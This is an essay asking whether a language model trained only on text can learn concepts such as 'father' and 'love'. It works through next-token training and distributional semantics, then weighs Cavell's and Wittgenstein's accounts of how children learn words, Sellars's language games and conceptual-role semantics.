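# Whether a system trained only on text can learn the concepts people learn along with words

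## The question and what a text-only system is given

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of writing. Chatbots built on such programs write fluently about fathers, promises and love, and philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what that fluency shows. The American philosopher Stanley Cavell (1979), in *Excursus on Wittgenstein's Vision of Language*, held that a child who learns a language learns what a father is and what love is, as well as the words for them. The child learns among people who feed her, correct her and make her promises. A text-only system is a language model trained solely on written text, with no images, sound, body or feedback from people. Whether it could learn what the child learns depends on what exactly it receives and on what counts as knowing what a father is.

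### Predicting the next token

Before training, a program cuts text into units called tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. The sentence "The father kept his promise." might become six tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives only the numbers.

The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called its weight. The network turns every token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through its layers. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens around it (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). In a model that predicts the next token, this information comes only from the tokens before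 it. The vector for "his" can thus include information from "father". At the end, the network produces a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "The father kept his", an imaginary model might give 0.20 to "promise", 0.15 to "word", 0.10 to "distance", 0.05 to "temper" and 0.00001 to "pumpkin", and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens.

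The training program then compares this forecast with the text. It computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln P(actual token | preceding tokens)

With "promise" at 0.20, the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. A probability of 1 would have brought the loss down to zero, and a probability of 0.02 would have put it at 3.91. If the writer had perversely written "pumpkin", the loss would have been 11.5. The same sum for the whole sentence, with invented probabilities, looks like this (the first token has nothing before it and drops out):

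| Preceding text | Actual next token | Probability given to it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | father | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The father | kept | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The father kept | his | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| The father kept his | promise | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The father kept his promise | . | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The total is about 12.25, an average of 2.45 per token.

An algorithm then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. The slope of the loss with respect to each candidate's score is that candidate's probability, minus one if it was the actual next token. The slope for "promise" is therefore 0.20 − 1 = −0.80, which pushes its score up strongly. The slope for "word" is 0.15, which pushes its score down less strongly, and the slope for "pumpkin" is close to zero. After the step, the probability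 of "promise" in this context might rise to 0.21, which would lower the loss to 1.56.

Developers repeat this process over enormous corpora, which Millière and Buckner say often run to trillions of words, gathered from web pages, books and much else. A base model is a language model that has had this next-token training but no further training on instructions or human ratings. It continues text plausibly but is not much good at following instructions or holding a conversation.

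"Word" would have made equally good sense, because a father who keeps his word keeps his promise. The loss does not reflect this, or whether the sentence is true. The probabilities settle near the proportions in which people write the alternatives only after training on a great many texts. Nobody approves or disapproves of anything during this process, and the only signal is which token a writer put next.

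We cannot conclude that a system lacks concepts just because it was trained only to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this sort of inference the redescription fallacy, because it confuses a system's training objective with a complete description of what the system does. A model trained only to predict text may, for instance, come to translate between languages. They also caution against treating such abilities as mysterious, since researchers can often trace them to the corpus. For example, it is unsurprising that a model trained on thousands of chess transcripts produces plausible chess moves. Rejecting the inference does not show that a text-only system has concepts.

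### The company a word keeps

The usual explanation for why predicting tokens could teach a system about meaning is the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. In *Distributional Structure*, the American linguist Zellig Harris (1954) defined a word's distribution as the sum of its environments, meaning the other elements that occur with it, each in its position. He compared "oculist" with "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". The first two occur in almost the same sentences, apart from unusual ones such as those explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor with a fancier title. "Lawyer" shares only some of these environments, since people write about having their eyes examined by an oculist but seldom by a lawyer. Harris concluded that differences in meaning correlate with differences in distribution.

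Later users sometimes make this claim stronger than Harris did. He thought that the more two words' environments differ, the more their meanings differ, but only roughly. He did not think a linguist could fully define a word's meaning from a list of its neighbours, and he denied that the structure of form and the structure of meaning are identical. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who suggested the oculist example to him, doubted even the modest version and held that nobody could establish distributional correlates of meaning differences.

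Word vectors follow from Harris's idea by counting. Take a corpus, choose some context words, and count how often each falls within, say, five words of the word under study. The counts below are invented:

| | son | married | nursed | pie | ripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| father | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| mother | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| pumpkin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 4 |

Each row is a vector. A common measure of the closeness of two rows is their cosine, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With counts like these, a cosine of 1 means that two words have the same proportions of neighbours, and 0 means that they share none. For "father" and "mother", the sum of products is 87 and the lengths are √91 and √94, so the cosine is 0.94. For "father" and "pumpkin", it is 0.10.

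The program places "father" close to "mother" and far from "pumpkin" without being given a definition of "father". But the cosine is a single number, so it doesn't show what kind of similarity it measures. "Hot" and "cold" also appear with many of the same words, so their cosine is high even though they are opposites. Finding out how fathers differ from mothers requires comparing the separate columns, where "nursed" accounts for most of the difference in this toy case.

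Instead of keeping a table of this kind, a language model starts with arbitrary numbers for its vectors and adjusts them in training. The result is still related, because mostly the same tokens follow "father" and "mother". A network can therefore lower its loss by giving the two words similar vectors, from which it computes similar predictions.

The slogan for this idea comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth (1957), in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" Textbooks routinely quote him alongside Harris. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, reread both men's writings and found two quite different theories. Harris wanted to describe language completely without relying on history or meaning. For Firth, the words that habitually occur near a word supplied one of several levels of its meaning ("milk" habitually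 occurs near "cow" but not near "tigress"). Another level was the "context of situation", which covered the people taking part, what they do besides talking, the objects around them and the effect of their words. His student T. F. Mitchell applied this approach to the markets of Cyrenaica, in what is now Libya, relating the language of buying and selling to the traders' activities, attitudes, occupations and origins.

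Firth wrote that a linguist who studies kinship terms, such as "father", must attest each of them in contexts of situation and also present them in their most common collocations. By that standard the table above is incomplete, and a larger corpus would not complete it. Brunila and LaViolette judge that Harris's approach dominates computational work on meaning, even though Firth provided its most famous line. They seem right. People often cite that line to support learning meaning from text alone, which Firth did not endorse.

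### Four things "having the concept" can mean

Two people can agree on everything a chatbot does and still disagree about whether it has the concept of a father, often because they mean different things by "having a concept". At least four meanings are worth distinguishing.

Inferential grasp is using a word correctly in statements and in reasoning from one statement to another. Someone with an inferential grasp of "father" will conclude from "Tom is Ann's father" that Ann is Tom's child, but not that she is his only child. They will accept that an adoptive father is a father even if he has no biological children, and will see why people argue about whether a sperm donor is one. Of the four, this seems the most likely to come from text, since people write such reasoning down all the time or leave traces of it in what they take for granted.

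A word refers when it picks out a particular thing or kind of thing in the world. When a woman writes "my father is ill", she means one particular man, even if she is wrong about his age, job and illness. For a text-only system, the question is whether its word "father" is about fathers in any sense, or is only a mark that its readers take to be about fathers. The answer depends on grounding, which is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing it is about, so a high score on a reasoning test does not settle it. Philosophers disagree about what grounding requires.

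Recognition is the ability to tell, by perceiving something, whether a concept applies to it. Fathers are hard to recognise because fatherhood does not show in a stranger's face, so people rely on signs, such as a small girl running to a man at the school gate. Pumpkins are much easier to recognise. A text-only system cannot recognise either unaided, because it cannot see. If somebody describes the scene to it, that person has already done at least part of the recognising.

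Participation is taking part in the practice to which a word belongs. A man participates in fatherhood, well or badly, when he acknowledges a child and other people hold him to it. A child participates too, by having a father and calling out to him, whether or not he answers. Cavell's claim about what children learn depends heavily on participation.

People usually acquire all four together, which is why the single word "concept" usually covers them, but someone can have some without the others. A baby who reaches for her father recognises him and has a place in the family, but she has almost no inferential grasp. An anthropologist who has read everything about the kinship terms of a people she has never met may reason with those terms faultlessly and refer to the right relations. Yet she might fail to pick out the right uncle at a wedding, and no one there would owe her anything as a niece.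 Whether a system has a concept is therefore four questions. Passing an exam in family law is some evidence that a language model has inferential grasp, but passing a hundred more would be no evidence of participation.

### Pure and impure cases

Developers train most of the leading systems of 2026 on images as well as text, and some on sound too. Millière and Buckner describe two further steps after next-token training. Developers first train the base model on selected examples of prompts with suitable responses, then adjust it using responses that people have ranked, to favour helpful, honest and harmless output. Many developers also have a model attempt programming or mathematics tasks and strengthen whatever led to attempts that pass an automatic check. Each of these additions supplies something that next-token training on text leaves out. Images show how things look, rankings show which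 responses people prefer, and automatic checks give consequences to what the system does.

Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that training on human preference rankings can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world, which next-token prediction does not appear to do. Someone who accepts this argument could consistently hold that the word "father" refers to fathers when a chatbot uses it but not when its base model does.

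Three kinds of model come close to the pure case:

- Word vectors from text alone, such as those that the word2vec program produced from 2013 on. These are clean but crude, with one vector for each word whatever the sentence.
- Large base models whose corpus was text, such as the original GPT-3 of 2020. They have wide abilities but are hard to question, because they continue a question as readily as they answer it. Newer ones also have a purity problem, since web pages now contain a good deal of chatbot output, and some influence of the human raters probably gets in with it.
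- Small models that researchers train from scratch on text they have chosen themselves, sometimes in amounts nearer to what a child hears. Here the experimenter knows exactly what went in. When such a model fails, however, its size may be to blame rather than its diet.

Systems trained on more than text can still provide evidence about text-only systems. If a chatbot trained on pictures and ratings as well as text succeeds at something, the success cannot be credited to text, because any part of the training may have produced it. Failure is more informative, because if such a chatbot lacks an ability, a similar system trained only on text would probably lack it too. This inference is uncertain because later training can hide what a base model could do. For example, if a company trains its chatbot to deny having feelings, the chatbot's answers about feelings will reflect company policy as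 much as any grasp of the concept. A system can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Buckner caution that success is open to doubt too, since a model may have met the test items in its corpus or may exploit some superficial regularity in them.

The most informative experiments compare two models that differ in one part of their training, either a base model and the same model after training on ratings, or a text-only model and an otherwise identical model also trained on images. The abilities that only the second model has are a fair measure of what text left out, at least for models of that size.

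## Learning a word as learning a form of life

Comparing two models cannot show what a child gets that both models lacked. Cavell's Excursus, a chapter-length part of *The Claim of Reason*, examines what the child gets, though it does not discuss machines that talk. Cavell uses mostly small domestic scenes to ask what we call "learning a word" and what makes it right to use the word in a new context.

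### Augustine's picture

In *Philosophical Investigations*, the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) criticises a passage from Augustine's *Confessions*. Augustine describes how, as a small child, he watched his elders name things and move towards them, and worked out from their faces, eyes and gestures which things they meant. He gradually learned what the words stood for, and then used them to express his own wishes. Wittgenstein sees in this a picture of all language, in which words name objects and a word's meaning is the object it stands for. The picture fits "table", "bread" and people's names much better than it fits "five".

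Wittgenstein imagines a language that Augustine's picture would fit. A builder and an assistant have only the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls out a word and the assistant brings that kind of stone. Children in a tribe of such builders would learn the words by training, because they could not yet follow an explanation. An adult would point to a slab, say "slab" and get the child to fetch one. The pointing alone would not determine what the child learned, because the same pointing with different training would produce a different understanding. Wittgenstein compares the pointing to a brake lever, which is only a brake lever when the rest of the mechanism is there. He calls the words together with the activities around them a language-game, and says that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life. By a form of life he means, roughly, the shared activities,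 reactions and interests within which words have their use.

The builders cannot ask what anything is called. Asking for a name is a further language-game, and it takes some preparation. If I point to two nuts and say "That is called 'two'", a learner may think that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. If I hold up a chess piece and say "This is the king", I help only someone who already knows what a piece in a game is. Augustine's account leaves out this preparation. Wittgenstein says it describes the child as if he had arrived in a foreign country already having a language, only not the local one.

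This criticism also weakens a quick argument that text-only systems cannot learn what any word means because nobody points at things for them. If pointing fixes a meaning only when much else is already in place, then the lack of pointing is not obviously what would stop these systems from learning meanings. They may also lack the other things that pointing depends on.

### From "pumpkin" to "I promise"

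Cavell first considers the idea that a child who learns a name learns that any sound like the one she heard names any object like the one she was shown. But "rat" sounds like "cat", and a rat is somewhat like a cat, so a child who had learned what to call a cat would also have learned what to call a rat. Requiring exact similarity does not help, because no two cats are exactly alike in any sense that explains anything. He is left with the answer that a sound that counts as the word "cat" names objects that are cats, which is true but is what he was trying to explain.

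When an adult points to a pumpkin and says "Pumpkin" to a child, is she telling the child what a pumpkin is or what the word means? Cavell was surprised that his first response was "You can say either", because it suggests that knowing what a thing is has a lot to do with knowing what people call it. But he thinks this response holds, at best, for people who already have a language. You can't tell an infant what a word means before she knows how to ask for a meaning, just as you can't lend her a rattle before she knows what borrowing is. Hearing the word doesn't teach her what a pumpkin is either, since knowing that includes knowing that it is a fruit, that it goes into pies and that this one is old and misshapen.

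One day Cavell said "Kitty" and pointed to a kitten, and his daughter made the sound and pointed too. He smiled and hugged her, she did it again when the next cat came by, and "kitty" went into her Baby Book as a new word. Some weeks later she smiled at a piece of fur, stroked it and said "kitty". Cavell was disappointed at first, because she apparently didn't know what the word meant. Then he thought, more happily, that she might mean by it what he meant by "fur", "soft" or "nice to stroke". Or perhaps she was saying something closer to "I like to be petted" or "I remember how pleased you are when I say this", rather than classifying anything. She did much more with real kittens, squealing the word over and over, squatting down and stretching out her arm.

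Cavell doubts that these are definite alternatives that an observer could choose between. He says kittens do not exist in her world yet because she has not acquired the forms of life that contain them. Similarly, cities and mayors will not exist in it until long after kittens do. If she keeps making such leaps and he keeps looking and smiling, she will learn both what the word means and what a kitten is.

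This sounds perverse, and Cavell has an imagined critic object that any sensible person would say the girl has learned the name of an object, and would take it for granted that she can't yet do everything with it that adults can. Cavell replies with a child who pastes bits of paper on jars and says they are his labels, and another who says "Let me pay" and hands the clerk the money for a puppet show. We want to say that the second child is paying, but not the way we do it, and then we find it hard to say how it differs. Cavell suggests that we are describing the child as if he had already mastered the adult activity, and that we should add something like "He was Uncle Croesus today". The child is playing, but in earnest, because he knows that he will be an adult, wants to be one, and knows that he can't really do these things yet.

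An older child knows how to ask for a name and knows what a fruit is, so "That is a pumpkin" teaches her both what the word means and what a pumpkin is. Cavell then turns to words whose meaning adults show by how they act. When a parent says "I love my love", the child learns what love is, and whatever the parent does will be love in that child's world. If the parent mixes it with resentment and intimidation, the child will look for that mixture when she later looks for love. "I'll take you tomorrow, I promise" begins to teach her what a stretch of time is and what trust is, and what the parent does the next day shows her what trust is worth. "Put on your sweater" teaches her what commands and authority are. If giving orders makes the parent anxious, she learns that authorities are anxious.

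A child whose parents call every squash a pumpkin can correct the mistake with an encyclopaedia. What she learned about love from her parents is harder to correct, because their love was her first example of it, not a statement about it. Cavell grants that people go on to learn other things about love, trust and authority, presumably with help from friends and novels. A text-only system can learn from an enormous number of novels, but it has never experienced that first example of love.

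### Initiation

Cavell bases his claim about fathers and love on these scenes, and he makes the same claim about names and about expressing a wish. Adults begin by initiating a child into the forms of life that turn sounds into words, and in which people name, call, point and show affection, rather than by telling her what words mean or teaching her what objects are. *Enter the Child* (Beckwith, 2022) develops this contrast between initiation and instruction by considering how we learn the words for love.

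For initiation to work, adults must make themselves exemplary and take responsibility for the authority they assume. The child must be able to follow them naturally, which means that she looks where a finger points, laughs at what they laugh at, and finds the same things alike and the same things painful. She must also want to follow them, so she has to care about their approval and prefer a smile to a frown. "Teaching" then amounts to showing her what adults say and do, and accepting what she says and does as the same thing. When the daughter first said "kitty", her father accepted the sound she made as the word he had just said.

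Wittgenstein describes teaching similarly. He would use examples and practice to teach the concept "same" to a learner who lacks it, letting her go on or holding her back, and influencing her with signs of agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement. This presupposes that encouragement works on the learner. Cavell imagines a child who responds the same way to a shout and a song, so that disapproval encourages him. Cavell doesn't explain why this so rarely happens. He says that the ability to follow is natural and "nothing more than natural", and he compares language to a thin net over an abyss.

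Meredith Williams's *The Human Form of Life* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In Williams's example, an adult and a child look at a ball, look at each other and say "ball". The adult can tell the ball from its name, but the child, who is only just acquiring language, cannot, so she isn't attaching a label to something she has already identified. For her, being a ball is simply what the thing is. She can name it only because people who are already competent supply the background she lacks. The argument is appealingly definite, but it relies on a claim about what infants can distinguish, which an experiment might show to be wrong. Cavell's argument is harder to test by experiment, which is a strength but also a reason to be suspicious of it.

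### Projecting a word

Cavell observes that people who have learned "feed the kitty", "feed the lion" and "feed the swans" understand when somebody one day says "feed the meter" or "feed his pride". He calls this projection, which is carrying a word into a new context in a way that other speakers accept. He considers this ability a criterion of having learned a word, so a girl who would use "feed" only about the family cat would not have learned it.

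Cavell defends this by considering how we could do without projection. We could say "put money in the meter", but "put" already covers an even wider range of uses than "feed", from putting a cup on a saucer to putting out the cat and putting on your best manner. It also loses a distinction, since "putting new material into the machine" might mean supplying the machine with material or building a new part into it. Or we could have a new verb for each case, so that we feed eels but "fod" lions and "fawd" swans. Cavell asks what people who spoke like this would be like. They would have to see no connection between giving food to a lion and giving food to a swan. If they wore special clothes or sang special songs for each, they would have to see no connection between those either. "Can everything be just different?" he asks. If every new instance had its own word, there would be no instances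 of anything, and so no concepts.

But only some projections are acceptable. You can feed peanuts to a monkey and pennies to a meter, but stuffing pennies into the monkey's mouth is not feeding it, and mashing peanuts into the coin slot is not feeding the meter. A lion that leaves its meat may be refusing food, but a swan that glides over a school of minnows is not. No book of rules settles all such cases in advance. Many philosophers hold that all things of one kind share a common property, called a universal, which we grasp when we learn the kind's name. Cavell thinks that universals don't settle these cases either. In his view, being willing to call things "the same sort" is the same as being willing to use the same word for them, so neither can explain the other.

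Cavell's other example is "turn down". A child who has learned to say "turn down the light" will accept "turn down the phonograph", where the action is almost the same. She will then accept "turn down the bed", "turn down the awning" and "turn down the offer", where less and less of the original action remains. *Wittgenstein and Forms of Life* (Donatelli, 2023) quotes an earlier passage in which Cavell says that nothing ensures that we will make the same projections or understand one another's. We mostly do, he says, because we share "routes of interest and feeling", a sense of humour, and a sense of what is outrageous and what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. He calls all of this "the whirl of organism".

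Phrases such as "turn down the offer" would be a poor test of a language model, because they are common in print and the model could produce them without projecting a word into a new context. A fair test would use a word in a context where no writer had used it before.

### Biology or culture

Whether a system without a body or a childhood could share a form of life depends on what a form of life is, and Wittgenstein said very little about that. Boncompagni (2015), in *Elucidating Forms of Life*, counts five uses of the phrase in the *Investigations*. Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, counts three, apparently because he leaves out the two in what used to be called the book's second part. Hacker denies that the concept is pivotal and considers it a minor sign of a large change in Wittgenstein's approach, from treating a language as a calculus to treating it as an anthropologist would.

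In section 241 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, an imagined objector asks whether human agreement decides what is true. Wittgenstein answers that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use, which is agreement in form of life rather than in opinions. Section 242 adds that communication requires agreement in judgments as well as in definitions, and uses measuring as an example. Two people may disagree about the length of a table, but if everyone's results for every table varied wildly from day to day, there would be no practice of measuring in which they could disagree.

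Some readers take forms of life to be cultures, which are many and change over time. Wittgenstein's drafts give this reading some support. Boncompagni finds that a passage of 1934–35 about an imaginary people with one word for green and red speaks of "a culture" where its German revision of 1936 has "a form of life". J. F. M. Hunter defended a biological reading, on which a form of life is something typical of a living being. This fits Wittgenstein's later remark that a dog can believe its master is at the door, but perhaps not that he will come the day after tomorrow. Newton Garver held that all human beings share a single form of life, and that the others belong to animals and to the peoples Wittgenstein made up. Boncompagni thinks that Wittgenstein moved from the view that there are many human forms of life towards the view that there is one, and that he used the phrase to direct attention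 to the life around our words, not to give a theory of what forms of life are.

Cavell distinguishes two dimensions of a form of life, a horizontal one of differences between cultures and a vertical one that is biological. Boncompagni places him nearer to the biological side. The Excursus draws on both dimensions, since its examples include the institutions of paying and promising as well as following a finger with one's eyes, which is not an institution. Williams argues that the two dimensions are inseparable even in an activity as cultural as using a metre stick, because the stick has to suit human hands and eyes.

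The dispute matters for text-only systems. Text is a good source if forms of life are mainly customs and institutions, because people write about these constantly, in etiquette books, contracts and court judgments. It is a worse source if forms of life consist mainly of reactions that people share before anyone describes them. Even a very good description of flinching in a novel does not make a reader who has never flinched start to flinch. The Excursus seems to depend most on the biological side, because the child has to follow adults before she has any customs.

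### From the child to the machine

Cavell makes one claim about what a child learns and another about how she learns it, which is through initiation. One could accept the first claim and still think that a machine might learn the same thing another way. Cavell supplies a premise for this view when he writes, "To know how to use the word 'anger' is to know what anger is." If a text-only system knows how to use "anger", it would seem to follow that it knows what anger is. Whether the system does know how to use the word depends on what "use" covers. Someone may use the word faultlessly in sentences about other people's quarrels and never have used it to warn a friend or to apologise.

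An obvious objection to any argument from childhood is that how someone came by a concept does not settle which concept it is, or whether it is one at all. Wittgenstein says several things that support this objection. He writes that pointing is important in training children because human beings happen to be like that, and that we could imagine it otherwise. He imagines one person who learns the rules of chess without ever seeing a piece and another who learns by watching and never formulates a rule, and both can play. He also says that our training explains how we came to follow signposts but not what following one consists in. So the mere fact that a language model had no childhood does not prove that it lacks the concepts people learn in theirs.

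But he immediately adds that a person goes by a signpost only insofar as there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. Following a signpost therefore still depends on the custom, even if it may not depend on the individual's history.

Cavell would reply to the objection that he was not offering a causal account. He says that Wittgenstein's question about what one must know in order to ask for a name is conceptual, not experimental, and that we had better be clear about what we call "learning a name" before we start experiments to find out how children do it. Initiation, in this sense, refers to what the learner has at the end, including a place among people who accept her words as words and hold her to them, so it does not compete with psychologists' theories of vocabulary growth. A pill that gave a man fluent French overnight could not also make it true that his daughter is relying on a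 promise he made to her in French last week.

I think this reply succeeds only for participation. Taking part in promising means standing in certain relations to other people. Those relations consist partly of what has happened between the people involved, so no change inside a machine could supply them. But the Excursus does not show that a system without such relations would be unable to reason correctly about who has promised what to whom, so the objection still stands for inferential grasp.

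The appeal to what we call learning also carries a risk for Cavell, because people project the words "learn" and "understand" too. Engineers say that a model learns, and few people are puzzled. Cavell asks whether someone who says "The battery refuses to respond" thinks of the battery as stubborn. Presumably they don't, but the phrase still makes sense. So does a customer's complaint that a company's chatbot promised her a refund, though she expects the company to pay. Her use of "promised" resembles our saying that the boy at the puppet show "paid". The large difference is that we say this of the boy partly because he is growing into someone who will pay, and next-token training is not leading a base model towards anything of the kind.

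Cavell distinguishes what words mean from what we mean in using them on an occasion. Perhaps, then, a system's words have their dictionary meanings and lack only someone who means something by them. But Conant (2005), in *Stanley Cavell's Wittgenstein*, warns against treating the distinction as two layers of meaning, one of which would be complete without the other. On his reading, we can't ask what a large class of sentences mean before asking who might say them, when and to whom. If he is right, Cavell's followers can't grant that the machine has the whole of word meaning and say that it lacks only a speaker's purpose. Cavell's own wording leaves more room for this division than Conant's does. In a passage Conant quotes, he writes that we can understand what someone's words mean without understanding why she says them.

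Cavell's account of the word "we" suggests that the machine also lacks the standing to say what "we" would call something, since it is not one of the people the word covers. According to Cavell, a speaker who says "We wouldn't call that a promise" speaks on her own authority, much as she does when she declares an intention, and is not predicting what people will say. A base model comes to produce the same sentence through training in prediction. To infer from this alone that the model can only predict would be the redescription fallacy, and its verdict may be more reliable than most people's.

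Two readings of Cavell remain. On one, the practice into which adults initiate a child is recorded in what people write. A large corpus contains quarrels over broken promises from far more families than a child sees from the inside, with the excuses, the reproaches and the occasional forgiveness. It also contains people's projections of words into new contexts and the replies that accepted or rejected them. Cavell says that teaching a child involves more than we know or can say, but this doesn't rule out learning from text, because a network learns from how people use words and doesn't need them to explain, for example, why we can "turn down" an offer. Cavell's attack on universals also supports this reading, because it leaves no hidden universal that a child could grasp and a machine would miss.

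On the other reading, only someone who reacts and cares can enter the practice. A text-only system meets neither of the conditions that Cavell sets for the child. It does not laugh at what we laugh at or prefer anyone's smile to a frown, and no one accepts its words as what we say. In *What Does It Mean When We Say*, a student essay that applies Cavell to language models, Zhou similarly distinguishes reproducing the patterns of a practice from taking part in it, and suggests that systems which kept learning from other speakers might begin to take part.

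The readings lead to different predictions about new projections. If people agree in their projections because they share interests and feelings, a system without them should make errors where its corpus has few examples to copy. Researchers can look for such errors, for instance with unfamiliar colour metaphors. If the system does as well as people, that would be evidence that text records enough of the practice for inferential grasp, but it would not count against the view that promising and being a father are things one has to do.

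## How much of the use of a word is in text

A use theory of meaning holds that the way people use a word, rather than an object or idea attached to it, determines what it means. Readers of Wittgenstein often credit him with such a theory. Whether it supports the claim that a text-only system can learn what words mean depends on how much of that use is recorded in text. A corpus of trillions of words contains many examples of people using words, but people also use words when they shout them up the stairs, or when they get up and do what somebody has asked.

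### Three kinds of transition

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars described speakers as going from position to position in a game, and he distinguished three ways they do this. Going from one sentence to another is a move, going from something perceived to a sentence is a language entry transition, and going from a sentence to an action is a language departure transition. *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* (2025) recommends examining language models with this division, but does not do so in any detail.

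Suppose a girl hears a key in the lock, sees a man in the hall and calls out "Daddy's home!" Her call is an entry. If the man turns out to be the lodger, somebody corrects her. A novel might contain the same scene: "She heard the key in the lock. 'Daddy's home!' she called." The novel reproduces the girl's words but only describes the sound and the man. So for a model, the entry becomes a move from words about a key to words about a father.

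Text preserves inferences better than it preserves other parts of a word's use, because both the premise and the conclusion are sentences. For example, a reader can infer "Ann is Tom's child" or "Tom is older than Ann" from "Tom is Ann's father". But writers seldom spell out inferences this obvious. Hardly anyone writes "My father is older than I am", so a model has to learn that fathers are older than their children from sentences whose writers took it for granted, such as "My father was thirty when I was born".

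When a man says "I'm her father, I ought to go" and fetches his coat, a text can contain what he says and describe the coat, but his going happens outside the text.

| Transition | Example | What a text contains | What it only describes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | From the sound of the key to "Daddy's home!" | The words she calls out | The key, the man in the hall | Hearing and seeing him; being put right about the lodger |
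| Move | From "Tom is Ann's father" to "Ann is Tom's child" | Both sentences, or traces of the step | Nothing | Steps that no writer ever relied on |
| Departure | From "I'm her father, I ought to go" to going | The words he says | The coat, the journey | His going, and what it costs him if he stays at home |

A few words are exceptions to this pattern. A corpus contains real commas, so a model that learns the word "comma" is trained on commas themselves as well as on descriptions of them. Some actions also consist of writing. In many countries, a man can become a child's legal father by signing a form that says he is. A corpus may include signed forms of this kind, but only as copies, and copying a form does not create the duty to pay child maintenance that signing it can.

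It is less clear whether a model's step from one sentence to the next is a move in Sellars's sense. He wanted to allow that a creature could make moves "because of the system" without having any rules in mind. His example was a bee, whose turns and wiggles occur because they belong to a dance, although the bee doesn't have the dance in mind. Natural selection explains how this can be, and training plays a similar role for a network, whose weights have their values because those values fitted the patterns in the corpus. But Gauker (2025), in a chapter comparing Sellars with Donald Davidson, objects that Sellars does not clearly explain what his moves and transitions are. If a move needs only the right sort of history, a base model makes moves, but it probably doesn't if a move needs someone whom others could criticise for making a bad one.

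### Meaning as conceptual role

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. One way to defend this opinion is conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply this view to machines in *Meaning without reference in large language models*.

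Piantadosi and Hill's best example is the postage stamp. Most of us picture a small paper rectangle, but we can also imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, stamps larger than a house for very big packages, and scent stamps for intelligent ants. Nobody considered all of these when learning the word, so they conclude that the things the word picks out cannot determine the concept. In each case, roughly, you pay for the stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards appeared, everyone knew straight away that they could buy stamps with them. People also reason about things that don't exist, for example that if San Francisco had a king, he would presumably live in the Presidio, the old army post by the Golden Gate.

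Piantadosi and Hill take the equation force = mass × acceleration as an example from the philosopher Ned Block. It doesn't quite define any of its three terms, and few people who use it could say what a force or a mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about it are not meaningless. They think much of our vocabulary is like this. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, we cannot tell which meanings a model has from its training data or objective, and would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

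They also explain how text could supply these relations. People's concepts shaped their writing, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the text, as one can infer gravity from the moon's movements. They compare text to a projection, which shows something with many dimensions in only a few, and point to mathematical results on reconstructing a whole system from a record of one quantity.

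A pendulum illustrates how this can work. Say that its position at time t is x(t) = sin t, in suitable units. Its velocity is then cos t. We need both numbers to know what state the pendulum is in, because at its lowest point it may be swinging either way. Now suppose that we have recorded only the positions. We can look up where the pendulum was a quarter of a cycle earlier:

x(t − π/2) = sin(t − π/2) = −cos t

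This is the velocity with its sign reversed, so the record of positions already contained the velocities. But no record of positions, however long, can show how heavy the weight on the end is, because an ideal pendulum swings at the same rate whatever its weight.

By analogy, a learner might recover from text whatever parts of the use of "father" affect what people write, but could not recover any others. The parts that affect writing are probably more numerous than we would guess, and Piantadosi and Hill's main aim is to show that such guesses are unreliable.

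Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models capture human concepts perfectly. They treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, important for some concepts but not others. They also grant that, in 2022, even models trained on images couldn't simulate how their own behaviour affects their surroundings and lacked knowledge of the goals and desires that drive people's use of words.

The roles Piantadosi and Hill describe are relations between internal states. Sellars's roles begin in perception and end in action, and philosophers call these "long-armed" roles. The postage stamp example arguably supports Sellars, because paying, sticking and delivering are things people do. Piantadosi and Hill could answer that the concept of a stamp only has to be connected with the concept of paying, whether or not the thinker ever pays for anything. This answer seems right for inferential grasp.

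### Mastery without a separate semantics

Gubelmann (2023), in *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks*, comes to a similar conclusion by treating understanding as a skill. He holds that a system understands a language if it can perform genuinely linguistic tasks about as well as people and adapt to new tasks by itself. He contrasts this with reciting from memory and relying on shallow shortcuts. He sees no need for a further, almost mysterious ingredient such as conscious experience. He concluded that no system yet understood language, but that later systems of the same kind could in principle.

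Gubelmann was judging systems such as BERT and GPT-3 at the end of 2022, so his "not yet" is out of date as a report on what models can do, but his argument about the criteria doesn't depend on it. In a footnote, he allows that most Wittgenstein scholars may disagree with him, because their idea of understanding includes a normativity that in practice applies only to human beings. By normativity they mean that there are right and wrong ways to go on using a word, and that speakers are answerable for using it correctly. Someone who insists on this won't count any amount of skill as understanding.

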